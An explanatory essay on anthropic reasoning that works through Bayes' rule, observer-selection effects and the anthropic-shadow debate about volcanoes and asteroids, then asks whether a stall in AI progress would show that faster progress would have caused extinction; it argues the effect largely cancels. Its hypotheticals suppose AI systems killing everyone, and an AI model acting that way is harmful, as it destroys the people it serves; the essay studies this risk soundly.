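# Using anthropic reasoning to update on AI progress

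## What is being asked, and which ideas does the answer need?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. Cosmologists and philosophers developed it for questions such as why the universe permits life, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the pace of AI progress. Suppose that progress stalls, and for two years new models barely improve on old ones, against nearly every forecast. Someone then suggests that AI killed everyone in the worlds where it kept improving, so the only people left to look at the record see a stall. On this view, the stall is evidence of a danger we escaped, and we should fear AI more than we did before.

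The word "anthropic" here comes from "anthropic principle", a term the cosmologist Brandon Carter coined in 1974, and does not refer to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Carter came to regret the term because the subject is observers of any kind, not humans in particular.

The two-year stall is hypothetical. In this report, a slowdown is a period in which AI capabilities advance less than forecast, whatever the cause. The press came close to announcing one in its coverage of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputed that reading. Measured progress has been fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024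 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

The reasoning does have advocates. Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, ask whether a war over Taiwan that slowed AI development would be a "future anthropic shadow". Karlin goes further in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, arguing that anyone who thinks AI is dangerous, coming soon and hard to make safe should take seriously the prospect of a disaster by the early 2030s that falls short of extinction but sets AI back by years or decades. Karlin assumes that the anthropic step is valid and does not defend it. The phrase "anthropic shadow" comes from an older debate about asteroids and volcanoes, where it means the past histories that left nobody to observe them. People told a similar story about the faults that stopped the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008.

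### Three claims about AI

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three claims: that AI is dangerous, that a catastrophe will happen, and that powerful AI is near. "AI is dangerous" means that if people build AI above a certain level of capability, the chance of extinction is high. This conditional claim can be true even if nobody ever builds such AI. "A catastrophe will happen" is a claim about the actual future. "Powerful AI is near" is only about timing, and a person can believe it while expecting the result to be harmless.

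If we set aside disasters caused by weaker systems, simple multiplication connects the three:

P(catastrophe by 2035) = P(powerful AI by 2035) × P(catastrophe by 2035, given powerful AI by 2035)

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035, and a 20% chance that it causes catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe by 2035 is then 10%. After two years of stalled progress, this person lowers the 50% to 30%. The chance of catastrophe by 2035 falls to 6%, but only because powerful AI now looks further off. The person still thinks it has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives by then.

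The 20% can also change, depending on why progress stalled. A law that slows developers down while safety researchers catch up would be a reason to lower it, and a war that ended all cooperation between the countries building AI might well be a reason to raise it.

Most ordinary evidence about the pace of AI bears mainly on how near advanced AI is. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the length of software tasks models can complete grew on trend or somewhat above it in 2025, and treats this as a reason to expect fairly fast progress to continue for longer. A reader could accept this argument and still have no view on whether the resulting systems would kill anyone.

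The argument from the stall needs a more specific claim than any of the three, namely that AI progress without the slowdown would probably have led to human extinction. This report calls this the danger hypothesis. It requires lethal AI to have been near, because the missing progress must have been enough to reach a lethal level within the two years in question. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but thirty years away should therefore reject the danger hypothesis for this stall.

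### Bayes' rule in odds form

Whether a stall supports the danger hypothesis, or any other, is a question about evidence, and the standard tool for such questions is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:3 on a hypothesis mean one chance for it against three chances for its rival, which is a probability of 25%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Thomas (2024) says in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in nearly these words, that learning something shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

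For example, suppose the hypotheses "powerful AI is near" and "powerful AI is far off" start at even odds, 1:1. Suppose also that a two-year stall has a 10% chance if powerful AI is near and a 30% chance if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is 10:30, or 1:3. After a stall, the odds are therefore 1:3, and the probability that powerful AI is near drops from 50% to 25%.

Only the ratio of the two chances matters. If they had been 1% and 3%, the stall would have been far more surprising, but the conclusion would have been the same. If both had been 1%, the stall would have been very surprising but would not have favored either hypothesis. An improbable event supports a hypothesis only if that hypothesis makes the event more probable than the rival does. People who find a slowdown uncanny tend to overlook this and treat the surprise itself as evidence of something hidden.

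The prior odds matter just as much. Thomas gives the example of a medical test that comes out negative for fewer than 1% of people who have a disease. Jones tests negative, which is strong evidence that Jones is well. But suppose the doctors had excellent grounds to think Jones was ill, at odds of 999:1, and healthy people test negative 99% of the time. If ill people test negative exactly 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1:99, so the odds of illness fall to about 10:1, and the probability that Jones is ill is still about 91%. Statisticians call it base-rate neglect to consider only the test result, and Thomas thinks much of the writing on anthropic shadows makes this mistake.

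Your current estimate must equal the average of the estimates you might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by the chance that you end up with it. In the example, the overall chance of a stall is 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. If there is no stall, the likelihood ratio is 90 to 70, and the probability that powerful AI is near rises from 50% to 56.25%. The average is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 56.25%, which is the original 50%. So if a stall would raise your estimate of some danger, the absence of a stall must lower it, and anyone who would have treated steady progress as a bad sign cannot also treat a stall as one.

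The rule applies even to outcomes that nobody could observe, because the average covers everything that might happen, whether or not anyone is there to see it. A defender of the anthropic story therefore can't escape it by replying that nobody could have seen the alternative. "No stall" includes both fast progress that people survive and fast progress that kills them. Extinction by AI would be strong evidence that AI is dangerous, if anyone were left to update on it, so the outcomes with survivors must, on average, be evidence against danger. This holds for someone who starts from fixed prior odds and updates on what happens in the world. SSA and SIA, defined below, differ on the separate question of whether one's own existence should change those odds to begin with.

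### The fishing net

The idea that only survivors see the record is an appeal to a selection effect. The standard illustration is a fishing net, which Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose you catch a hundred fish from a pond and every one is longer than six inches. If the net catches fish of all sizes equally well, this is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. If even 5% of the fish were small, the chance of catching a hundred large ones would be about 0.6%, compared with 100% if there were no small fish. But if the net has six-inch holes, you would catch only large fish under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence about small fish.

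So far this seems to favour the person with the theory about the stall. Survivors can only observe a history that somebody survived, so perhaps such a history is as uninformative as the catch. But Thomas shows that the catch is uninformative only if Sarah, who does the fishing in Thomas's version, knows how big the net's holes are. If she has no idea, a catch of only large fish is some evidence that the pond has no small ones, even though the net could not have caught any.

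Sarah also has two pieces of evidence: the catch, and the fact that the net has six-inch holes. Once she knows about the holes, the catch adds nothing, but the holes may themselves be informative. In the usual telling they are not, because we picture a shop-bought net whose maker had never heard of this pond. Suppose instead that the maker studied the pond and designed the net to hold every fish in it. Suppose also that such a maker chooses six-inch holes for every pond without small fish and, by mistake, for 5% of the ponds that have them. Then the holes alone favour "no small fish" by 20:1, and Sarah, starting from even odds, should be about 95% sure that there are none.

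She could not have caught a small fish in either version, but the versions differ in whether the holes have anything to do with the fish. So besides knowing that some observation was impossible, we need to know how the filter came to be there and whether that depends on what we want to learn. In the AI case, the filter is human survival, which depends heavily on how dangerous AI is.

A known filter can even be useful. Sandberg recounts in *Observer selection effects* how the statistician Abraham Wald advised on aircraft armour in the Second World War. Analysts had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back. Wald recommended armouring the places where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

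An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because the person drawing a conclusion could not have observed some of the possible outcomes. Bostrom's main example is the origin of intelligent life. However rarely it evolves, everyone who asks how rare it is will trace their origin to a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth therefore fits the hypotheses that it is rare and that it is common on Earth-like planets equally well, provided that both make it likely to arise somewhere. If a hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely have stayed empty, our existence is evidence against it. Bostrom notes that Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White reject this treatment because they think we need to explain why life arose on this planet in particular, which is more probable if life is common.

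Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that reasoning about observers needs its own theory, since the same logic applies to any set of things whose selection is uncertain. That seems right for the net and for Wald's planes. Cases are harder when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, and philosophers have proposed special rules for them.

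### SSA, SIA and the reference class

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers in the actual world. Since you don't know which world is actual, you weight the possible worlds by their prior probability. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes this as a two-step lottery that first picks a world with at least one observer and then picks an observer within that world.

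Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all possible observers. You therefore scale each world's weight by the number of observers in it, before you learn anything else about yourself.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100, each in a numbered room. Before you look at your number, the odds of the small world to the large one are 1:1 under SSA and 1:10 under SIA. You then see that you are in room 7. The chance of this was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so the likelihood ratio is 10:1 in favour of the small world. The odds are now 10:1 under SSA and 1:1 under SIA, where the two adjustments cancel.

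The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. It might be all humans, all intelligent creatures, or a narrower group. SSA gives no definite answer until you specify the class.

Suppose 90 chimpanzees occupy rooms 11 to 100 of the small world. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, the chance of being the human in room 7 is 1 in 100 in either world, so SSA leaves the odds at 1:1. If they don't, SSA gives 10:1 again. SIA gives 1:1 in both cases. Neal (2006) proves in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the choice of reference class always cancels out under SIA (which Neal calls "SSA+SIA"), provided that the class includes everyone who could have observed what you observed. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which reasonable people may do differently. Neal rejects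 the comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world, while deciding whether chimpanzees count does not, so that decision should not change what anyone concludes about the coin.

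## Does having survived hide how dangerous the past was?

People who interpret a stall in AI progress as a sign that we escaped disaster are extending an older argument about natural disasters. Geologists estimate how often large asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt by counting the traces of past events. If one of those events had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. Some writers conclude that this effect, called the anthropic shadow, makes the count too low, and that nature is more dangerous than its record suggests.

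### The factor of 5.5

The best-known version of the claim is a short calculation. It first appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) based a general warning on it. The calculation concerns a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. In each period of a million years, such an eruption happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. In the example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

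Imagine 1,000 planets like ours going through one such period. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive it on 50. At the end there are people on 550 planets, and on 50 of those they find traces of an eruption. A survivor therefore has a 50 in 550 chance, or 1 in 11, of finding an eruption in the past, although the chance of one was 1 in 2. In general:

chance of an eruption in the past, given survival = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

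Dividing 1/2 by 1/11 gives 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. They take it to mean that the real probability of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history.

The factor grows as the event gets deadlier. For a rare event it is close to 1/Q, so if humanity would survive only one time in a hundred, the factor is nearly 100. When Q is zero, anyone alive to check will find no such event in the past, whether the event is rare or common. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody can use the historical record to estimate how probable a disaster is if no one could survive it.

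They expect the bias wherever a hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, remains poorly understood, and has left its evidence mainly on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. The risk of colliding with a passing black hole does not, because astronomers estimate it from what they know of nearby space. Nobody has found a trace of a body 100 kilometres wide hitting the Earth in the last million years, but we would not be here to look for one if it had happened, so in their view the absence of such a crater does not show that the danger is negligible.

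They also use the argument against a well-known case for the safety of particle accelerators. The fear was that high-energy collisions might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than accelerators would reach in the near future. They took the survival of the Earth and the Moon as reassurance. Ćirković and colleagues reply that vacuum decay has a Q of zero, which makes any estimate based on that survival completely unreliable.

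### Estimates that try to allow for survival

Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that our survival doesn't rule out cosmic disasters sterilising the average region of space every 10,000 years, because our region may have been very lucky. They therefore looked for evidence that our survival could not have distorted.

Some disasters are easy to check for by looking at other planets and stars. If planets and stars often collapsed into black holes, astronomers would not see so many very old stars, or the other planets of our solar system still intact. Vacuum decay is harder to check for because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If vacuum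 decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough for a late planet to form and produce observers, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

To put numbers on this, they took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average wait for a disaster. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that delay cuts the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. An observer's chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did would be 5% if τ were 2.5 billion years, 1% if it were 1.6 billion and 0.1% if it were 1.1 billion. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. Since dangerous collisions, if there are any, would be at least a thousand times more frequent in nature than in accelerators,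 they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Their bound does not cover disasters that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how likely natural causes are to wipe out our species. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, which gives humanity a chance e^(−μt) of lasting at least t years. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is 99.8% at a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, but about one in a million at roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one, and they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly no higher than 1 in 14,000. If a ratio of ten to one is enough to rule out a rate, the limit drops to 1 in 87,000. With the same ratio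 and the two million years that the genus *Homo* has lasted, it drops to 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether survival had distorted the result. A species becomes an observer, in their sense, when it can collect and analyse data about its own past. If that takes a long time, every observer will find a long record of survival, even if most similar species died out early. They tried four models of the transition to being an observer. In the simplest, the transition happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds on μ always rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the transition is, because the few species that survive a high extinction rate must become observers unusually fast. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the transition typically takes a million, the species that become observers do so in about 1,000 years. Their records of survival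 would be much shorter than ours.

The second and third models, in which the rate rises over time or the transition takes several steps, give similar results unless it is nearly impossible for observers to appear early. In the fourth, the transition takes a fixed time. If that time is 200,000 years, every observer's species has survived at least that long, so on their calculation our own survival gives no information about the extinction rate. They find this model implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing does not look fixed. The bounds are also consistent with evidence from other species, whose survival had little effect on whether we would exist. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for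 mammals are well below 7 in 100,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that survival could hide a high rate of extinction, but they argue that it probably hides very little in our case.

### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas rejects the correction, arguing that two effects cancel. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal disasters are rare. But given that survival, the disasters in the record point to a rate higher than the observed one. The observed rate is therefore a good estimate of the true one. In Thomas's view, writers who worry about the anthropic shadow concentrate on the second effect and neglect the first.

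The argument starts with an ordinary coin. Jacob is bored at home and flips a coin that may be biased. He gets k heads in n flips. If the coin's chance of heads is p, the probability of that result is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

This is highest when p equals k/n, and the peak narrows as n grows. After many flips, Jacob should be confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he has seen.

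Suppose a dog, Gemma, also watches the tosses, and each time she sees heads she barks with known probability 1 − q. She never barks during the run. Thomas shows that her silence gives Jacob no reason to revise his estimate of the chance of heads upwards, even though quiet runs tend to have few heads. Given that Jacob counted k heads, the probability that Gemma stayed quiet is q^k, whatever the coin's bias, p. Her silence therefore multiplies the probability of his evidence by the same number for every value of p, which leaves every likelihood ratio unchanged.

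The volcano problem has the same structure, with eruptions in place of heads and extinctions in place of barks. We can see the cancellation using the figures from the 5.5 example. Suppose q is 0.1 and Jacob gets one head in 11 flips and no barks. He wants to compare the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance of heads is 1/2 | Probability if it is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
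|---|---|---|---|
| No barks in 11 flips | 0.14% | 39.1% | 281:1 for 1/11 |
| One head, given no barks | 38.6% | 9.9% | 3.9:1 for 1/2 |
| One head and no barks | 0.054% | 3.86% | 72:1 for 1/11 |
| One head in 11 flips, with no dog in the room | 0.54% | 38.6% | 72:1 for 1/11 |

The factor of 5.5 comes from the second row. If the chance of heads is 1/2, one head in 11 is what we should expect from a quiet run, and Jacob's result favours 1/2 once he takes the silence as given. But the silence itself favours 1/11 over 1/2 by 281 to 1. Together, the silence and the result favour 1/11 by 72 to 1, the same ratio as if there had been no dog.

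The mistake is to treat the probability of an observed frequency, given the rate, as if it were the probability of the rate, given that frequency. Take a million planets where the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 and another million where it is 1/11, with Q at 0.1 on all of them. As Ćirković and colleagues noticed, after 11 periods the survivors on the first group of planets will have had one eruption on average, and they would be wrong to infer a rate of 1/11. But someone whose planet has had one eruption does not know which group it belongs to. About 540 planets in the first group have survivors and exactly one past eruption, against about 38,600 in the second, so nearly 99% of the planets with that history have the lower rate.

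A longer model in *Anthropic Shadow* in fact gives the same answer. In it, a disaster strikes in each of N periods with chance α and is fatal with chance β. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

The factors containing α are the same as for the coin, and β appears only in the last factor. So with the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues adopt, the most probable value of α is k/N, however deadly the disasters are. But a short record can hide β, because a record with no disasters gives no evidence of how deadly one would be.

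The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody could survive. The record is certain to contain none, but the fact that people are still alive after many generations is evidence that such disasters are rare. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make you confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The chance is probably slightly above zero, so the observed frequency is probably an underestimate, but that is true of any coin with such a run and isn't caused by the need for observers to survive.

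How informative survival is depends largely on how the sample was chosen, as with the fishing net. If a researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence that their diet is healthy. If the researcher seeks out ten centenarians instead, their age is almost no evidence of this. Neither case is quite like ours, because nobody picked us out, before or after the danger. Thomas uses an observer who was never at risk to decide which case is the better guide.

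### The observer on Mars

Jack lives on Earth in the nth generation of humans, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both study the record of eruptions on Earth. Jill could have found that humans on Earth had died out, which Jack could never have observed. If the anthropic shadow affects how the record should be interpreted, it should do so only for Jack.

Thomas supposes that Jack and Jill share what they know. Both then know how the eruptions work, how often they have happened, and that humans are still there in the nth generation. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill", so Jack only has to learn which of the two he is. There were exactly two possibilities whatever the true rate of eruptions, and there is no reason to think "I am Jack" more probable at one rate than at another, so learning that he is Jack cannot change his estimate of the rate. He should therefore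 believe what Jill believes, and Jill has no reason to correct the eruption record for having survived it.

Jack, like Jill, does not know in advance that there were no fatal eruptions. Before he learns where he lives, he could be on Mars for all he knows, so he has to learn that he is a human of the nth generation, just as Jill has to learn that such humans exist.

The step from Jacob to Jill is weaker, because a fatal eruption changes how many people there are, whereas Gemma's barking does not. If Jill didn't yet know which person she was, she would be more likely to learn that she is Jill in a world with few people than in one with many, so learning it would favour worlds in which humanity died early. This reasoning leads to the doomsday argument that extinction is more likely than ordinary evidence suggests. Thomas avoids it by holding that people should match their beliefs to the known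 chances in normal situations, when they know who they are, and accepting whatever this implies for people who don't know who, where or when they are. Thomas expects this view to be controversial. SSA and SIA also treat the step from Jacob to Jill differently.

Survivors make bad decisions if they always take their own survival as given and never treat it as evidence. Insisting that they must do so is another way to defend the factor of 5.5, because it would remove the first row of the table and leave only the second. Suppose a skydiver picks one of two unmarked parachutes, knowing that one fails once in 1,000 jumps and the other 999 times in 1,000, and lands safely. If survival is no evidence, the skydiver has no reason to keep the same parachute for the next jump and would accept a small payment to swap. People who always swap survive both jumps about once in 1,000 attempts, while people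 who keep the first parachute survive both about half the time.

The comparison with Jill also helps with the missing crater. A million years without an impact from a body 100 kilometres wide would be strong evidence, for her and for us, that such impacts don't happen every 100,000 years. If they happen once in a billion years, a million years is too short for anyone to learn much about the rate, and our having survived doesn't make it harder.

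### What the corrected estimates leave out

If Jack and Jill should agree, the methods designed to remove the bias must go wrong somewhere. Thomas finds that the correction used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues throws away evidence. It takes as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and counts only what their lasting 200,000 years adds to that. In the fixed-time model it adds nothing, because the first fact already includes the second. But the first fact is itself strong evidence that the extinction rate is low.

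What we know is that humanity has lasted at least 200,000 years and became an observer within that time. For a given rate μ, the probability of this is

P(humans become observers within 200,000 years, given that they last that long) × e^(−200,000μ)

The first factor does not depend on μ, because natural disasters do not alter how quickly a surviving species learns to study its past. It therefore cancels out of every comparison between rates, leaving the simple formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started from. In all four of their models, including the one with the fixed time, a rate of 1 in 100 million per year is still about a million times better supported than one of 7 in 100,000. Their original bound holds, and they did not need to argue that observers could have appeared early. As with Jones's medical test, someone who began with overwhelming reason to expect a high rate could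 still expect one.

The argument from the date of the Earth's formation is similarly roundabout. Tegmark and Bostrom take it as given that observers evolved here and ask what the late date adds. Thomas replies that we also know that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the average wait were 4.5 billion years, the chance of lasting that long would be about 5%. So survival taken at face value rules out average waits shorter than 4.5 billion years, while the indirect method, at the same confidence level, rules out only those shorter than 2.5 billion. By the same reasoning, Hut and Rees could count the Earth's survival as evidence. These corrections all depend on the claim that Jack should reason as Jill does.

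### Could natural risks still be higher than they look?

In 2022, Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defended the anthropic shadow against a similar objection, that safe worlds end up with more observers, so we probably live in one. They grant that this refutes extreme claims, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but think it fails against milder ones. Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets on which life has a 1% chance of lasting, and 10 safe planets on which it always lasts. Life survives on about 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 safe ones, so most survivors live on dangerous planets.

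The arithmetic is right, and Thomas could accept it. Before we consider survival, the odds that a planet is dangerous are 1,000 to 1. Survival is a hundred times more probable on a safe planet, which brings the odds down to 10 to 1. Survival is therefore still evidence of safety, and the conclusion that our planet is probably dangerous comes entirely from the assumption that dangerous planets are so much more common. That assumption needs support from outside the historical record. Turchin offers some, including computer models by Toby Tyrrell in which luck played a large part in keeping Earth-like planets habitable. Some hazards may also come with any planet that can support life. Impacts probably gave us the Moon, may have brought water, and killed off the dinosaurs, which made room for mammals. If the models are right, they are a reason to expect more danger than the record shows, but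 that reason doesn't depend on any theory about observers.

Turchin is mainly concerned with human actions. Suppose a sterilising disaster has an even chance of happening in every 100 million years. The Earth would have had about one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years, yet it would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million. The risk is that a small human disturbance could trigger a long-overdue disaster. Turchin takes runaway warming most seriously. A naive reading of the past puts the tipping point somewhere between 15°C and 45°C above present temperatures. Turchin divides these figures by ten, a rough allowance for the anthropic shadow that does not come from a climate model. This gives a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which warming could reach this century.

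Thomas's model assumes that an eruption is equally likely in every generation. It does not cover hazards that build up over time, for which a quiet past is less reassuring about the future. But Jill would have the same worry about the Earth as Jack, so this doubt is about the constant rate and doesn't depend on who survived.

A warm spell about 55 million years ago, when temperatures rose by up to about 8°C and later returned to normal, shows the difference between the two kinds of doubt. Turchin suggests that there may have been a 99% chance of runaway warming, and that we see only the history in which it did not happen. But a safe return is a hundred times more probable if the climate was stable than if it had a 99% chance of running away, so it is evidence of stability for Jack as much as for Jill. Turchin's better reply is that the earlier episode may be a poor guide to the present one,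 because carbon dioxide is rising faster now than it did then and, by some estimates, the sea floor and the frozen ground hold ten times as much methane.

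## Does a slowdown in AI progress suggest that faster progress would have killed us?

The volcano debate is about a long record of disasters, some of which might have been fatal. A slowdown in AI progress is a single event, not a disaster, and the claim is that we are alive because of it. A small example with invented numbers is enough to work out whether the slowdown is evidence that faster progress would have been dangerous.

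### The calculation

Suppose two hypotheses about the last two years start at even odds. Under the danger hypothesis, fast progress had a 90% chance of killing everyone by now. Under the safety hypothesis, it would have killed nobody. A slowdown had a 10% chance under either hypothesis, perhaps because the only likely cause was a fire at a chip factory. Everyone survives a slowdown. In 1,000 worlds of each kind, we would expect the following:

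| What happened in the two years | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, everyone survives | 100 | 100 | 1:1 |
| Fast progress, everyone survives | 90 | 900 | 10:1 for safety |
| Fast progress, everyone dies | 810 | 0 | Only possible under danger |

People remain in 190 of the dangerous worlds, and 100 of those (53%) had a slowdown. People remain in all 1,000 safe worlds, and 10% of those had a slowdown. A survivor is therefore 5.3 times as likely to see a slowdown if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who starts at even odds and applies this ratio will conclude that AI is 84% likely to be dangerous.

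But the odds among survivors already favour safety by the same 5.3 to 1, because the chance of survival is 0.19 under danger and 1 under safety. Multiplying the chance of survival by the chance of a slowdown given survival gives 0.19 × 0.53 = 0.1 under danger and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 under safety. The odds therefore stay at 1:1, as the first row of the table shows directly. Thomas found the same cancellation for volcanoes, using a record of eruptions instead of one slowdown.

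Someone who starts out 50% confident that faster AI progress would have killed us should drop to 16% on learning only that humanity is still alive. If they then learn that progress slowed, they should go back up to 50%. The slowdown does raise their estimate, but only by reversing the drop caused by learning that humanity survived.

The 5.3 is the right number for someone whose odds already take survival into account. Suppose a scientist returns from two years in Antarctica without news, sees that the harbour is full of people, and then holds even odds on danger. If a newspaper then reports that AI stalled, the scientist should move to 5.3 to 1. But to hold even odds after seeing the harbour, the scientist must have left home with odds of 5.3 to 1 on danger, so the report only restores the original odds. The mistake is to combine odds from before the two years with a ratio that assumes survival.

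None of this depends on the particular numbers. Let s be the chance of a slowdown and d the chance that fast progress would have killed everyone by now, if the danger hypothesis is true. Then:

chance of survival under danger = 1 − (1 − s)d

chance of a slowdown under danger, given survival = s / [1 − (1 − s)d]

The product is s, which is also the chance of a slowdown under safety, so the correct ratio is 1 whatever the values of s and the lethality d. The mistaken ratio, 1 / [1 − (1 − s)d], grows with d and as slowdowns become less likely. If fast progress was certain to kill everyone, the mistaken ratio is 1/s, which is 10 for a slowdown with a 10% chance and 100 for one with a 1% chance. This may be why a very surprising slowdown feels so sinister.

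Only the second row of the table should change people's minds. Surviving two years of fast progress is ten times as probable if such progress is safe as if it is dangerous, so anyone who does should lower their estimate of the danger from 50% to about 9%. Someone in a stall is therefore right to be more worried than someone in a world where AI kept improving and did no harm. I think much of the appeal of the selection story comes from this comparison. But in a stall we only miss a test that AI might have passed, which is no reason to raise our original estimate of the danger.

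### Deaths that would already have happened

The 0.9 in the example is the chance that fast progress would have killed everyone within the two years. Only deaths that would have happened by now can create a selection effect on who is alive to observe progress today. If fast progress would lead to extinction in 2035, people in the fast worlds are still alive in 2026, and they see fast progress.

If the chance that fast progress would have killed everyone by now in a dangerous world is 0.01 instead of 0.9, with everything else unchanged, then fast progress has killed everyone in 9 of the 1,000 dangerous worlds. Of the 991 with survivors, 100 (10.1%) had a slowdown, compared with 10% of the safe worlds. Even the mistaken ratio is then only about 1.01. The dangerous worlds might still have a 90% chance of extinction in the 2030s, but that danger has not yet affected who is alive to look at the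 record.

So to accept the selection story, someone has to believe that the systems built so far, or slightly better ones, would already have caused extinction. People who worry a lot about AI do not usually write as if they believed this. For example, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refuses, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The plan is to buy time before anyone builds superintelligent AI, and it would make little sense if the next few months of progress were enough to kill everyone.

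Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also places the danger in the future. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he thinks current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement but may be able to soon. A LessWrong commenter, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), puts Amodei's estimates of the chance of doom at 15–25%. An estimate like that can be high because of what AI may do in the coming years, so it does not support a high value of d for the past two years.

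The Taiwan example has the same problem. Miller and Turchin credit the writer Gwern with suggesting that a war there would cause hardware shortages and pause AI development worldwide. If the war and the lethal AI both lie in the future, nobody has died yet, so the ordinary selection effect does not apply. Defenders of the idea would need a different claim, that future survival affects what people should expect to see now.

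A slowdown also has to be long enough to matter. If a company loses six weeks, the danger hypothesis requires that six more weeks of progress would have killed everyone. This could be believable if a system was about to redesign itself, but it is much harder to believe about an ordinary step from one model to the next.

### When danger causes the slowdown

The example has so far assumed that a slowdown is equally probable on both hypotheses. This is reasonable if the slowdown is caused by a factory fire, but less so if the people building AI can see signs of danger and stop.

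Suppose a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening if faster progress is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. A slowdown then favours danger by 3 to 1 and raises the probability of danger from 50% to 75%. This update doesn't depend on the fact that we survived. An observer on Mars who heard that the developers had stopped would draw the same conclusion, just as someone who sees a building being evacuated has some reason to suspect a fire.

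Adding the selection story would again exaggerate the evidence. With d at 0.9, the chance of survival under danger is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Among survivors, the chance of a slowdown is 0.81 in dangerous worlds and 0.1 in safe ones, a ratio of 8.1 to 1. But survival is also less likely in dangerous worlds, and multiplying by 0.37 to account for this brings the ratio back down to 3 to 1.

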